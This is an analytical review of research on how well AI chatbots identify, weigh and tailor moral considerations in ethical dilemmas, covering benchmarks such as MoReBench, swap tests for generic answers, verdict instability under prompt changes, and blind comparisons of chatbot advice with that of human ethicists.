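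Their benchmark, MORPH-1K, has 1,000 short cases. GPT-5.4 wrote them to cover 50 combinations of moral concerns, such as harm, cheating and betrayal, in four settings that range from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders. The researchers then added several kinds of noise: the emotional passages from Shaw and colleagues, irrelevant details within the case, and old chat histories on unrelated topics. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of every version.

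To compare two lists, a separate program turns each feature into a long string of numbers that represents its meaning. It then matches each feature on one list with the most similar feature on the other, scores each match (1 means identical in meaning), and averages the scores. The researchers did this in both directions, because one list may contain everything on the other and more. They also compared lists from unrelated cases to see how high two lists would score with no moral content in common. These baseline scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model.

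Noise changed the number of features in most comparisons, but the average similarity between clean and noisy lists was 0.80 to 0.86, well above every model's floor. A much smaller model, with half a billion parameters, scored close to the floor or below it in several conditions, so the measure can detect failure. Kilov and colleagues conclude that noise mostly affects how finely a model divides its points and has little effect on their content.

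That conclusion is plausible, but an average can hide the loss of a single important consideration. Suppose a model lists ten features of a misconduct case. Its list for the noisy version matches nine of them, each with a score of 0.85, but omits the pressure that a manager put on a junior employee. If the nearest remaining feature scores 0.60, the average falls only from 0.85 to 0.825, far above any floor, although the analysis has lost the fact that changes the verdict. The researchers also combined three answers to each version before comparing them. A user normally gets one answer, which is likely to be less complete and less stable.

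A more fundamental limit of the test, which Kilov and colleagues acknowledge, is that a model that gave the same template answer to every case would score as perfectly invariant. So would a model that overlooked the same person every time. If an analysis of a hospital's staffing never mentions the patients, adding a story about a picnic won't change that, and the test will count the omission as stability. To rule out such failures, the researchers rely on earlier studies in which models did well on clean cases, but nobody graded the lists for these 1,000 cases.

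Moral features are also easier to spot in MORPH-1K than in the noisy cases in *Discerning What Matters*. The MORPH-1K researchers rejected cases with too little moral vocabulary and favoured the clearest examples of each concern, whereas the earlier study had deliberately removed such language. MORPH-1K therefore shows that current models can keep track of clearly marked features among irrelevant details, but it provides much less evidence about whether they can find features that the wording doesn't mark as moral. The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

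### Scoring the reasoning against experts' criteria

Checking whether a list is complete requires an independent account of what it should contain. In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 53 people with training in moral philosophy to supply one. For each of 1,000 dilemmas, an expert wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning about that case, and another expert reviewed them. Each of the 23,018 criteria has a weight from −3 to +3, with negative weights for things a good answer should avoid. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion.

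On average, 14 models satisfied 52.7 percent of the criteria for identifying relevant considerations, 53.6 percent for clear reasoning, 47.9 percent for logical reasoning, 50.1 percent for helpful outcomes and 81.1 percent for avoiding harmful outcomes. The logical reasoning criteria cover explaining how considerations bear on each other and making reasonable trade-offs, so of the five groups they come closest to measuring how well models weigh considerations. The models were therefore much better at avoiding harmful outcomes than at identifying or weighing considerations.

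Some of the omissions are serious. In a dilemma about using AI for mental health support, Gemini 2.5 Flash left out the patients. In another dilemma, pupils at a school chess programme rely so heavily on an AI tutor that their coaches fear for their critical thinking, but using it less might hurt them in a coming tournament. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026), a shorter account of the same benchmark, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the harm to learning but dropped it before reaching its answer. GPT-5 mini weighed the value of independent thinking against that of the tutor's help and suggested an adaptive approach.

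The low averages, though, describe the models' "thinking traces", the working that a model produces before it answers, whereas users mainly read the final answer. For most commercial models, only a summary of the trace was available. The standard is also very demanding. Experts wrote 500-word analyses of 30 of the dilemmas, and even those they intended to be of high quality averaged only 0.53 to 0.55 out of 1. An analysis may cover only half the criteria because it is short.

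*MoReBench* also has 150 cases in which models had to reason within a particular moral theory. They averaged 65.9 percent on Kantian ethics and 64.8 on utilitarianism, but 58.0 on virtue ethics and 56.7 on contractarianism, which treats morality as a bargain among self-interested people. These scores are relevant to the charge that asking about stakeholders and consequences favours consequentialism, because by this measure a user who asks for an analysis of duties should get one about as good as an analysis of outcomes. An analysis of character is likely to be weaker.

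### Whether the criteria were too strict

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* argues that the poor results come largely from how researchers asked the question and marked the answers. It gave models the same task as the experts, which was to write the criteria for a good analysis of each case. On 100 dilemmas, the criteria from Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89.0 percent of the experts' content, while its ordinary answers scored 70.9. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 88.0 and 68.2. The models could apparently identify many relevant considerations that they left out of their ordinary answers.

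This suggests that users could try asking a chatbot what a good analysis of the case would have to cover before asking for the analysis. But the size of the gain is doubtful. Llama 3.2 3B, whose ordinary answers scored only 54.4, covered 81.2 percent of the experts' content when it wrote criteria. Very small models may have nearly as much knowledge of ethics as the best ones, but it is at least as likely that the check was lenient, since the judge checked only whether the same underlying point appeared, and a broad criterion can cover many narrow ones.

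The paper also counts the points that only one side raised. In 100 cases chosen because the experts seemed to have the most unique points, 11 models together produced 5,748 points that the experts lacked, while the experts had 2,542 that the models lacked. About four fifths of the difference consists of practical wisdom, framing and reminders to be humble about what one knows. The experts had slightly more unique points about consequences, harms and benefits, with 917 to the models' 878. They more often raised effects on careers and reputations, on institutions and on relationships, while the models more often raised deception and dignity. Someone who wanted to know who would be affected, and how, would have gained from consulting both.

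A model may also know that a good analysis should be humble but fail to write one. *MORU a benchmark for generalized moral compassion* reports overall scores from 67.6 to 84.4 for ten models. The models were strong on minimising harm but consistently weak on intellectual humility and on caution towards unfamiliar kinds of entity.

The most contentious step in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* is its revision of the experts' criteria. Under *MoReBench*'s instructions, the experts were to write criteria that most good answers would meet, whatever their line of argument. GPT-5.4 classified 44 percent of the criteria as breaking this rule and generated proposed new wording, which Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked. With the revised criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

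| Model | Score with the experts' criteria | Score with the rewritten criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1 | 91.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 74.0 | 91.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.6 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.7 | 89.0 |

The first column weakens the pessimistic reading of the original results. Gemini 2.5 Pro's thinking traces met only 26.9 percent of the criteria for logical reasoning, the lowest figure of any model, yet its written answers score highest in that column. The measures aren't identical, but a gap this large suggests the summarised traces were a poor guide to the answers users would read.

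The second column is harder to interpret. Some of the original criteria combined several demands, and it is reasonable to separate them. But a criterion that applies to more good answers usually depends less on the facts of the case, so an answer can satisfy it with a general remark. Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scores within three points of the best model. The gap would probably be bigger if the rewritten criteria measured how well a model finds what is distinctive about a dilemma. The scores do show that current models reliably cover the main moral points of a well-described case, which is useful to someone who would have missed one. The experts' wording is a better test of whether an analysis engages with the particulars.

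No comparable scores exist yet for the newest models. Scale Labs, which helped to build MoReBench, ranks GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 on its public leaderboards, but only on other tests. The most relevant test measures whether an AI agent recognises that it lacks information and asks a suitable question. Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.7, and GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3. The tasks are not moral dilemmas, but a chatbot needs the same skill when a user's account leaves somebody out.

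## Whether the analysis fits the case or is generic

Users can get an accurate list of considerations and still learn little about their own dilemma. Some students complain that chatbots' ethical analyses are generic in this way. The complaint is hard to check by reading a single answer, because an analysis can look specific just because it repeats names and job titles from the user's message.

### A swap test

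A reader can test whether a chatbot's analysis fits a dilemma by replacing the names and job titles with those from a similar dilemma and counting how many points still hold. The points that fail depended on the facts of the first case.

Suppose a nurse in a care home discovers that a colleague has been sleeping on night shifts and asks a chatbot whether to report her. The chatbot responds with ten points. In a second case, an engineer at a train manufacturer has a colleague who copied old safety results into a new report.

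| Point in the nurse's analysis | Does it hold for the engineer? |
|---|---|
| The colleague could lose her job | Yes |
| People who depend on the colleague's work could get hurt | Yes |
| The employer's reputation could suffer | Yes |
| Loyalty to the colleague conflicts with honesty | Yes |
| Talking to the colleague first might solve the problem | Yes |
| The employer may have a policy on reporting | Yes |
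| Anyone who stays silent may share the responsibility | Yes |
| If the home suspends the colleague, one nurse will look after 30 residents at night | No |
| One resident has seizures at night and needs someone awake nearby | No |
| The colleague took a second job after the home cut her hours, so the manager shares the blame | No |

Seven of the ten points still apply after the swap, so only three depend on the facts of the case. Those three also help most in deciding what the nurse should do. The resident with seizures makes it dangerous to wait, and the staffing problem makes it dangerous to report the colleague without arranging cover. A nurse who read only the other seven points could miss both dangers.

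The result of the swap depends heavily on the second case. If the analysis were applied to the woman who promised to burn her father's letters, nearly all ten points would no longer fit, including the most generic, because she has no colleague and no employer. The two cases should therefore be similar, and researchers should put human analyses through the same swap for comparison. Judges also need to check that a specific point gives a reason for or against some option, because a point such as "The night shift starts at ten" can fit only the original case and still be irrelevant.

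The closest published test comes from peer review. In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 comment on the text of 4,805 scientific papers and compared its comments with those of each paper's human reviewers. About 31 percent of its comments on papers in Nature journals matched an individual reviewer's, as did 39 percent of those on papers at ICLR, a machine learning conference. When they shuffled GPT-4's comments between papers, the overlap fell to 0.4 percent for the Nature journals and 3.9 percent for ICLR. If GPT-4 had written much the same review for every paper, shuffling would have made little difference.

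This is good evidence that a model can make specific points when it has a long and detailed text to work from. But the measure overstates how specific they were, because a comment shuffled to a second paper counted as a match only if a reviewer of that paper had also made it. For example, GPT-4 often suggested experiments on more datasets, which might apply to hundreds of papers and still match none of their reviews. Of 308 researchers who received GPT-4's comments on their own papers, about 31 percent said the comments were about as specific as peer reviewers' or more specific than many.

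### What moral stages can and can't measure

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, are much more pessimistic, claiming that models give essentially the same response to every moral dilemma. They use the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, which sorts people's reasons into six stages. People at Stages 1 and 2 reason from punishment and self-interest. At Stages 3 and 4 they appeal to other people's expectations and to rules, and at Stages 5 and 6 to abstract principles that should hold for everyone. In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz considers stealing a drug he can't afford, to save his dying wife. "He might go to prison" is a Stage 1 reason, "stealing is against the law" is Stage 4, and "a life matters more than property" is Stage 6.

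Kasat and colleagues gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma, and had other models assign a stage of moral reasoning to each of more than 600 answers. Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86 percent of them. For people, the figures are about 20 percent at those stages and about half at Stage 4. The average stage hardly changed between dilemmas, from 5.28 for one about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. Telling the models to answer as a moral philosopher didn't change the average significantly either. Kasat and colleagues call the responses "logically indistinguishable" across dilemmas and suggest that the models have learned the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally underlies it.

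A stage score can't support the claim that the responses are indistinguishable, because it reflects only the kind of reason an answer gives, not what the reason is about. One answer might say that Heinz should steal the drug because his wife's life outweighs the chemist's property. Another might say that a doctor should tell a patient the truth because patients have a right to make decisions about their own lives. Both could score at the top of the scale, even though they share no points and neither would fit the other case.

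The intraclass correlation above 0.90 that Kasat and colleagues report does not establish that responses were nearly identical across dilemmas, as they interpret it. The version they used measures whether the differences between models stay the same from one dilemma to the next, and ignores any change that affects all the models equally. If three models scored 5, 5.5 and 6 on one dilemma and 3, 3.5 and 4 on another, the correlation would be a perfect 1, although every model had dropped two stages. The narrow range of averages is better evidence of uniformity, but only in the stages assigned to the responses.

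The scores also come entirely from other models. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that these judges may respond to high-minded wording, and recommend checking them against human scorers. They also report that some models combined Stage 5 or 6 reasons with choices more typical of Stage 3 or 4. This mismatch is hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people at any stage can argue for either choice. It would be worrying if it meant that the reasons had no bearing on the choice.

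The remaining finding is about style. The models' justifications nearly always appeal to rights, dignity and universal principles, which could make an analysis less specific. The rules of a particular care home, or what a sister expects, are typical Stage 3 and 4 considerations, and they often distinguish one case from another. To find out whether models neglect them, someone would have to compare the actual points made in the analyses.

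### Fewer arguments, and more general ones

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, compared the arguments made by people and models, though in public debates rather than personal dilemmas. They collected 1,039 short essays by invited writers from 195 *New York Times* debates and had five models write essays on the same questions. They counted an essay's main argument as unique if no other essay in its group made substantially the same one. Among the human essays, 65.3 percent of main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 percent among the models' essays. The gap was similar for longer essays from the *Boston Review*, at 78.6 percent for people and 18.4 percent for models.

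In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping basic hygiene and giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers said much the same. The other seven had more varied ideas, for example that purification rituals are a search for the sacred.

Essays with the same main argument can still support it in different ways, so Kim and colleagues also examined 16 debates in which several people and all five models had made the same main argument. In those debates, 41.0 percent of the people's supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1 percent of the models'.

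The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because editors who invite several writers to a debate usually want them to disagree, whereas nobody picked the five models for their differences. Ordinary people with the same dilemma might repeat each other more than these writers did.

Answers can converge without being generic. If five chatbots all warned the nurse that a suspension would leave one person with 30 residents, the warnings would be alike, but none would fit a different question. Kim and colleagues measured how much answers to *one* question vary, while the swap test measures whether an answer to one question would also fit another. Convergence matters most to someone who asks a second chatbot for a fresh perspective, since they may well get the same argument again.

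The wording of the supporting points is more relevant to whether the analysis is generic. People tended to mention particular cases, such as flood damage from Hurricane Sandy, and particular remedies, such as complex passwords and frequent software updates. Models more often wrote that cybersecurity failures create "significant externalities", or that "research indicates" something. Kim and colleagues describe the models' points as "portable", the quality a swap test would detect.

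Kim and colleagues checked how often essays on opposite sides of 26 debates used substantially the same supporting point. A point that works equally well for both sides probably doesn't depend much on the details of either. On average, 12.7 percent of the points in a model's essay also appeared in an opposing essay by another model, about twice the human rate of 6.5 percent. The models' points were therefore less specific to one side than people's, but about seven in eight still weren't shared. When Kim and colleagues counted only fully equivalent points, both rates were below 1 percent.

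Training may encourage common arguments. All six automatic evaluators in the study, including two trained on human preferences, favoured essays with common arguments over essays with unusual ones in most debates. If developers use evaluators like these to improve their models, a point that only one writer would think of is at a disadvantage.

### The same case with a different request

A swap test pairs the same analysis with a different case. Researchers can also keep the case and vary the request, for example by asking for the explanation before or after the verdict. If the verdict follows from the facts, that order shouldn't change it.

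van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four models decided who was at fault: the writer, the other person, both or neither. The models could also say that they needed more information. The standard request asked for a verdict followed by an explanation. For 100 of the original posts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared the results with three other formats.

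| Change to the request | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (the same request again) | 8.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Same instructions, moved to a separate set-up message | 22.5% |
| No instructions, only the post | 55.0% |

Moving the instructions changed more than a fifth of the verdicts, though it added nothing to the case. The largest change came from the format closest to everyday use, in which a person only describes the problem. The models blamed the writer alone in 38.2 percent of standard verdicts but in only 9.2 percent of these free-form replies, which mostly offered support and practical advice.

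The 55 percent figure is the least certain. The free-form replies had no labelled verdict, so another model had to infer one, and even two human annotators agreed on only 66 percent of the replies they checked. The sample also contained equal numbers of each kind of verdict, whereas in the full collection the models blamed the other person in more than half of the cases. Those verdicts were much more stable than the rest, so an ordinary mix of cases would probably show fewer changes.

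Most of the instability was in close cases. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva reworded the posts, verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for verdicts against the other person. A changed verdict in a close case means that something other than the facts decided the outcome, but it doesn't prove that the analysis is generic, because a very small influence can change the verdict when two options are nearly balanced.

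One of their examples also shows that an analysis can use the facts of the case to justify a verdict that depends on the wording. A writer's girlfriend gets anxious after caffeine, and when she asked for Earl Grey, the writer asked whether she was sure. Three of the four models said that nobody was at fault. The researchers then replaced the writer's closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four blamed the writer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet now called the same conduct "paternalistic". The criticism is about this couple and this cup of tea, and it would not fit most other cases. The new sentence reveals something about the writer's attitude, so some change in the verdict may be reasonable.

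Changing the format can change the verdict on a case, but models can also disagree when the format is fixed. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 medical dilemmas and required each answer to include a yes or no, several confidence ratings and a reason. The models disagreed on 27 of the 59 cases that all five answered. Their overall agreement had a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

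In 13 of the 27 split cases, only Llama-3-8B, a small and much older model, disagreed with the others. It answered no in 50 of the 60 cases, which looks more like general caution than a response to each case. In the other 14 split cases, about a quarter of all 60, the remaining four models disagreed among themselves. A user who saw five answers in the same layout could easily miss this.

Agreement on the verdict can also be misleading. Two of the researchers compared the models' reasons in seven of the cases where every model's verdict was no, and the reasons were materially different in two cases. The sample is tiny. The cases also had a median length of only 18 words, so the models had few facts to be specific about.

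### Whether fuller details make the analysis specific

A defender of chatbots can reply that a framework is meant to supply general headings. The Markkula Center's questions would still apply if the case were swapped for another, and they should. Some general points also belong in a good analysis. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* quotes a marking criterion that requires an answer to list "the stakeholders affected", which would suit any dilemma. And if the nurse hadn't thought of talking to her colleague first, the suggestion is useful to her even if it would suit many other people.

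This is a good reason to use general headings, but not to put only general points under them. A printed checklist would give the nurse the same seven points. Kilov and colleagues found that models' lists are stable, and a five-section prompt makes the lists longer, but neither shows that an analysis fits the case, since generic points can be both stable and numerous.

The more promising reply is that users get generic answers because they give too few details. *The Geometry of Language* (Astobiza, 2025) illustrates this, but does not test it, with medical cases written in vague and specific versions. In the vague version of one case, a patient must decide about a "treatment" that may "improve" her "condition". In the specific version, she has osteoarthritis, and the treatment is a hip replacement that could cause an infection or blood clots. Neither a person nor a chatbot could use the vague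 version alone to weigh the risk of clots against the benefit of walking without pain.

Astobiza then turned each version into a matrix of numbers representing how far apart its words are in meaning. The words were generally closer together in the specific versions, which Astobiza takes as a sign of clearer and more coherent ethical discussion. But words like "hip" and "osteoarthritis" are close because they often appear in the same texts, and neither people nor models analysed the dilemmas, so the study can't show that specific wording leads to better reasoning. The article is also inconsistent about which versions are the detailed ones.

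Kim and colleagues tested two remedies closer to what a user might try. One, asking a model for essays that differed as much as possible, raised the share of unique supporting points from 9.1 to 22.9 percent, still far below the 41.0 percent for people. A typical model's varied essays covered only about half of the distinct main arguments that people made. Combining all five models recovered 98 percent of the arguments that several people shared, but only 68 percent of those that one person made. Asking for variety therefore finds common arguments more reliably than unusual ones.

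The other remedy was to tell the model about a particular writer, including the writer's main argument, background and tone. This helped a little, and 18.4 percent of the supporting points were unique when the same model wrote for different people. But neither remedy gave the models more facts about the question, as the nurse could by mentioning the staffing problem or the resident with seizures. The peer review study is more encouraging on this point because GPT-4 had the text of each paper, but the study didn't compare those comments with comments on a short summary.

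If users leave out important facts, a chatbot could ask for them. The models in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study rarely did. They could reply that they needed more information, but they withheld a verdict in only 0.2 percent of cases when the explanation came first, and in 2 percent when the instructions were in the set-up message. Demanding a verdict probably discourages questions, so a chatbot told to ask them first might do much better.

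To test this directly, researchers could give a model the same dilemma as a short description, a full description, and a short description with instructions to ask five questions before the analysis. Judges who didn't know which analysis was which would then check whether each point also applied to a similar case. They would do the same with analyses that people wrote from the same facts. If missing details make the model's analyses generic, more points should fail to apply to the similar case in the second and third conditions than in the first.

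Researchers should report the number of general points as well as their share of the list. Suppose the questions led the chatbot to add three specific points to the nurse's list. Six of 13 points would then be specific to the case, up from three of ten, but she would still have the same seven general points to read. The questions might also help her more than the analysis does. If the chatbot asked who would cover her colleague's shifts, she could see the danger to the residents for herself.

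## How chatbot analyses compare with those people write

Even a fairly generic analysis may be better than what the nurse could get by asking a friend, writing to an advice column, or working alone. Several research teams have compared a model's moral advice or judgement with a person's, and readers usually liked the model's at least as much. How much we can conclude from this depends on who wrote the human text, who judged it, and whether the judges knew the source.

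### Blind comparisons of moral advice

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran an early blind test. They asked 68 students on an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why each of ten acts was or wasn't wrong. They chose the best student answer for each act and paired it with GPT-4's first attempt. Then 286 American adults compared the two answers in each pair, and only seven guessed that an AI had written some of them.

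The judges more often picked GPT-4's answer over the student's as the more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, fair and virtuous. The gap was largest for intelligence, with a median score of 3 on a scale where 10 means choosing GPT-4 every time. A judge who picked GPT-4 six times, the student three times and neither answer once would score 3. The two were level on compassion.

None of the acts was much of a dilemma. In one, a man robs a passer-by at gunpoint, and in another, someone wears a T-shirt to a funeral. Hardly anyone needs help to judge the robbery, so the test can't show whether GPT-4 would have been better at weighing conflicting reasons.

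*Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023) used real dilemmas and a much stronger human writer, Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University who answers readers' letters in "The Ethicist", a column in *The New York Times*. Terwiesch and Meincke took 20 letters from the summer of 2023, too recent to be in GPT-4's training data, and had GPT-4 answer them too. The judges were 100 people recruited online, a class of MBA students at the Wharton School, and 18 experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi). Some judges rated single answers for usefulness from 1 to 7, while others chose between Appiah's answer and GPT-4's. The researchers didn't tell the judges who wrote the answers, but many of the students and experts came to suspect that an AI was involved.

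| Judges | Average rating, Appiah | Average rating, GPT-4 | Choices in favour of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited online | 5.05 | 5.06 | 60% |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 51% |
| Experts | 4.94 | 4.92 | 55% |

The average ratings are almost identical. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, reanalysed the same data and found that Appiah's advantage, if he had one, was unlikely to exceed about a quarter of a point. But most of those ratings came from lay people and students. Only six experts rated single answers, and only eleven chose between pairs. Those eleven preferred GPT-4 55 percent of the time, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. The study is therefore good evidence that lay readers find the two kinds of advice about equally useful, but only weak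 evidence that this holds for experts.

A later study of a newer model was slightly more favourable to the model. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, and their ratings differed significantly on every quality except nuance. These raters were also lay people who didn't know the source of the advice, and Meincke and colleagues point out that GPT-4o may have seen some of the columns in training.

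Lay judges may miss what an expert does well, which may also be why philosophers' answers scored no higher than good lay answers in *Discerning What Matters*.

### Length, fluency and tone

A judge who prefers an answer may be responding to its reasoning or its style. A long answer can look thorough even when it repeats itself, and readers may take smooth prose or a confident tone as a sign of careful thought.

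The robbery case shows how hard it is to separate these influences. The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man and robbed "a hard-working person" to feed his addictions. GPT-4 wrote that he had violated the passer-by's right to safety and autonomy, and that buying drugs with the money would perpetuate a cycle of addiction. GPT-4's answer is a little broader and sounds more like a textbook. The student also made up the detail that the victim was hard-working. Any of these differences could explain a preference for GPT-4.

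Aharoni and colleagues only partly controlled for length. They limited GPT-4 to 600 characters, but its answers still averaged 405 characters, 25 percent more than the students' 324. When they later revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair, 80 percent of the judges identified it more than half the time. Seventy percent said the two kinds of answer differed in length, and the same share mentioned word choice. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference for GPT-4's answers to style.

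The Wharton comparison had better controls. Terwiesch and Meincke gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate and adjusted their instructions until the format matched. Its answers averaged 323 words and his 343, so extra length can't explain why the online judges preferred GPT-4, but tone might. Terwiesch and Meincke suspect that training on human feedback makes models agreeable and steers them away from controversial statements. Appiah similarly credits the AI's persuasiveness and its ability to find a "cultural average", according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine.

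Average ratings favour advice that every reader finds acceptable over advice that divides readers. An answer that every reader gives a 5 beats one that half give a 7 and half give a 1, which averages 4. Terwiesch and Meincke raise this problem themselves, suggesting that someone with a dilemma might be better off with one piece of advice worth a 7 and another worth a 1 than with a single piece worth a 5, because they can easily ignore the bad advice.

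Judges can also rate an answer as useful without noticing its mistakes. In one letter, a man with a secret trust fund has let his spouse, a doctor, believe that he works as a consultant, and he asks whether to confess. GPT-4's most specific point is that the doctor might have chosen to work less hard with a safety net. But the man wrote that he had repeatedly told his spouse there was no need to work, and that the doctor kept working out of passion for the job. GPT-4 also ignored his relatives, who had always advised him to keep the secret. The answer reads well, and a judge who skimmed the letter could easily give it a 6.

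Researchers could separate the effects of style and substance by rewriting Appiah's points in GPT-4's style and GPT-4's points in Appiah's. If judges care mainly about the reasons, they should still prefer the same points after the styles are swapped.

### Preferences when people know the source

People who consult a chatbot know its advice comes from an AI, so blind ratings are a poor guide to whether they will want or accept it. Meincke and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 642 people and the same 20 letters. One group read only the letters and said whether they would rather get advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI 27.4 percent of the time. A second group read both answers with the sources labelled and found the AI's more useful in 46.8 percent of cases. A third group read the answers without labels and found the AI's more useful in 53.7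 percent of cases.

Meincke and colleagues mainly take the jump from 27.4 to 46.8 percent to suggest that people warm to AI advice once they see how good it is, but they acknowledge that a change in the question may explain part of it. The first group chose an adviser, while the second judged which of two texts was more useful. Somebody could sensibly prefer ChatGPT's text and still want to take the problem to a person. The effect of labelling the sources is clearer, because the second and third groups answered the same question about the same texts. Labels reduced the share who preferred the AI's text by about 7 percentage points.

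For four letters, people favoured the AI less after reading its answer. The letters were about reserving a spot on a beach, paying to enter a Confederate historical site, rewarding the return of a stolen bicycle, and using ChatGPT for administrative work. Meincke and colleagues noticed that these letters were less emotional than the others, and that Appiah had given clear instructions where GPT-4 stayed abstract. They reached this explanation after seeing the results, and it rests on only four letters, but it fits the complaint that chatbots' analyses are generic.

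### Ways out of a forced choice

It is hard to tell from ratings of advice which ideas the advice contained. An adviser can, for example, suggest an option that the person hadn't considered. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared people and models on this task, using dilemmas that offer only two options.

They asked for two kinds of alternative. A compromise keeps an important aim from each option. For instance, the nurse could give her colleague until the next shift to tell the manager herself, and report her if she doesn't. A reframed alternative changes what the dilemma is about, for example by bringing in a new stakeholder or principle. The nurse could treat the sleeping as a staffing problem and ask the manager to restore the hours the home cut.

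Graduate students and people with graduate degrees wrote both kinds for 164 dilemmas, under supervision and without AI tools. Models wrote both kinds for the same dilemmas. People and models each wrote about 25 words per alternative, so length can't explain much of the result. In each comparison, judges recruited online chose between alternatives from two sources. The table gives the average share of comparisons that each source won, with 50 percent meaning no advantage.

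| Source | Compromise, overall | Compromise, feasibility | Reframed, overall | Reframed, feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 29.3% | 33.3% | 23.7% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5 | 58.0% | 49.8% | 67.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2% | 57.3% | 55.2% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 57.2% | 59.5% | 53.5% | 33.8% |

The models did clearly better than people overall. Their lead was less consistent on feasibility, which matters because an alternative is little use to someone who can't carry it out. On this measure, people's reframed alternatives did about as well as GPT-5's and better than Qwen's.

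Some of the gap may come from the conditions people wrote under. The writers aimed to cover at least 15 dilemmas in about two hours, which leaves roughly eight minutes for each pair of alternatives. They needed only enough English for the task, whereas the judges had to be native speakers and may have noticed awkward phrasing. Choi and colleagues explain how they screened the judges but don't say whether the judges knew who had written each analysis.

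Philosophy specialists also used checklists to score the reframed alternatives. For one item, they judged whether the proposal came from careful thought about the particular situation or from mechanically applying a general rule. GPT-5 scored 79 out of 100 on this item and people scored 59. This is some of the best evidence that a model's suggestions can fit a case better than those of educated people working quickly.

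In another part of the study, people chose what to do from four options: the original two, a compromise and a reframed alternative. They picked one of the new options 60.4 percent of the time when humans had written them and 62.2 percent when GPT-5 had. So people were hardly more likely to choose GPT-5's proposals, even though judges in the other experiment thought they were better. When 15 models made the same choices, they picked the human-written alternatives 41.0 percent of the time and GPT-5's 82.0 percent.

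The human and GPT-5 alternatives belonged to different dilemmas, so neither comparison isolates the effect of who wrote them. But something in GPT-5's alternatives seems to improve models' assessments of them much more than people's. This is a reason for caution about any study in which one model grades another's ethical analysis.

### Similarity to expert opinions

Du, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Complicated Ethical Dilemma Analyzers?*, used software rather than judges to measure how closely answers to 51 dilemmas from scientific research resembled a published expert opinion on each, in both wording and meaning. Four models averaged between 0.41 and 0.45 out of 1. Their answers were most similar to the experts' when introducing a case and naming its key factors (0.43 to 0.48) and least similar when saying how to resolve it (0.25 to 0.30). Four people without expertise also answered.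 They used far fewer of the experts' words than the models did, but the gap in similarity of meaning was smaller.

Du and colleagues conclude that models capture the main concepts in a dilemma but struggle with its complexities. This may be true, but the scores are poor evidence for it because the researchers had language models condense each expert opinion into five very short sections before the comparison. The models being tested wrote under the same five headings.

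In an example from their instructions, a postdoctoral researcher takes all the credit for a graduate student's discovery. The expert recommends that experienced scientists look into two of the postdoc's claims: that the student's experiments were obvious, and that either the postdoc or the student would have succeeded eventually. The condensed version omits both claims and recommends an independent review with "clear, context-specific criteria". A model that identified the claims would therefore gain little in its score, while an answer that would fit any dispute over credit could score well. The lay people were at a further disadvantage because they wrote short answers in their own way, and such answers were bound to share less of the experts' wording.

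### Agreement among models and among physicians

People often disagree with each other, but all these comparisons treat the human answer as a single thing to match or beat. Soffer, Nesselroth and colleagues (2024) measured this disagreement in *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B wrote 1,248 multiple-choice questions on topics from the American College of Physicians' ethics manual, then answered them. Twelve physicians from various specialties and countries each answered about 125. The models agreed with one another 76.8 percent of the time, compared with 55.9 percent for the physicians.

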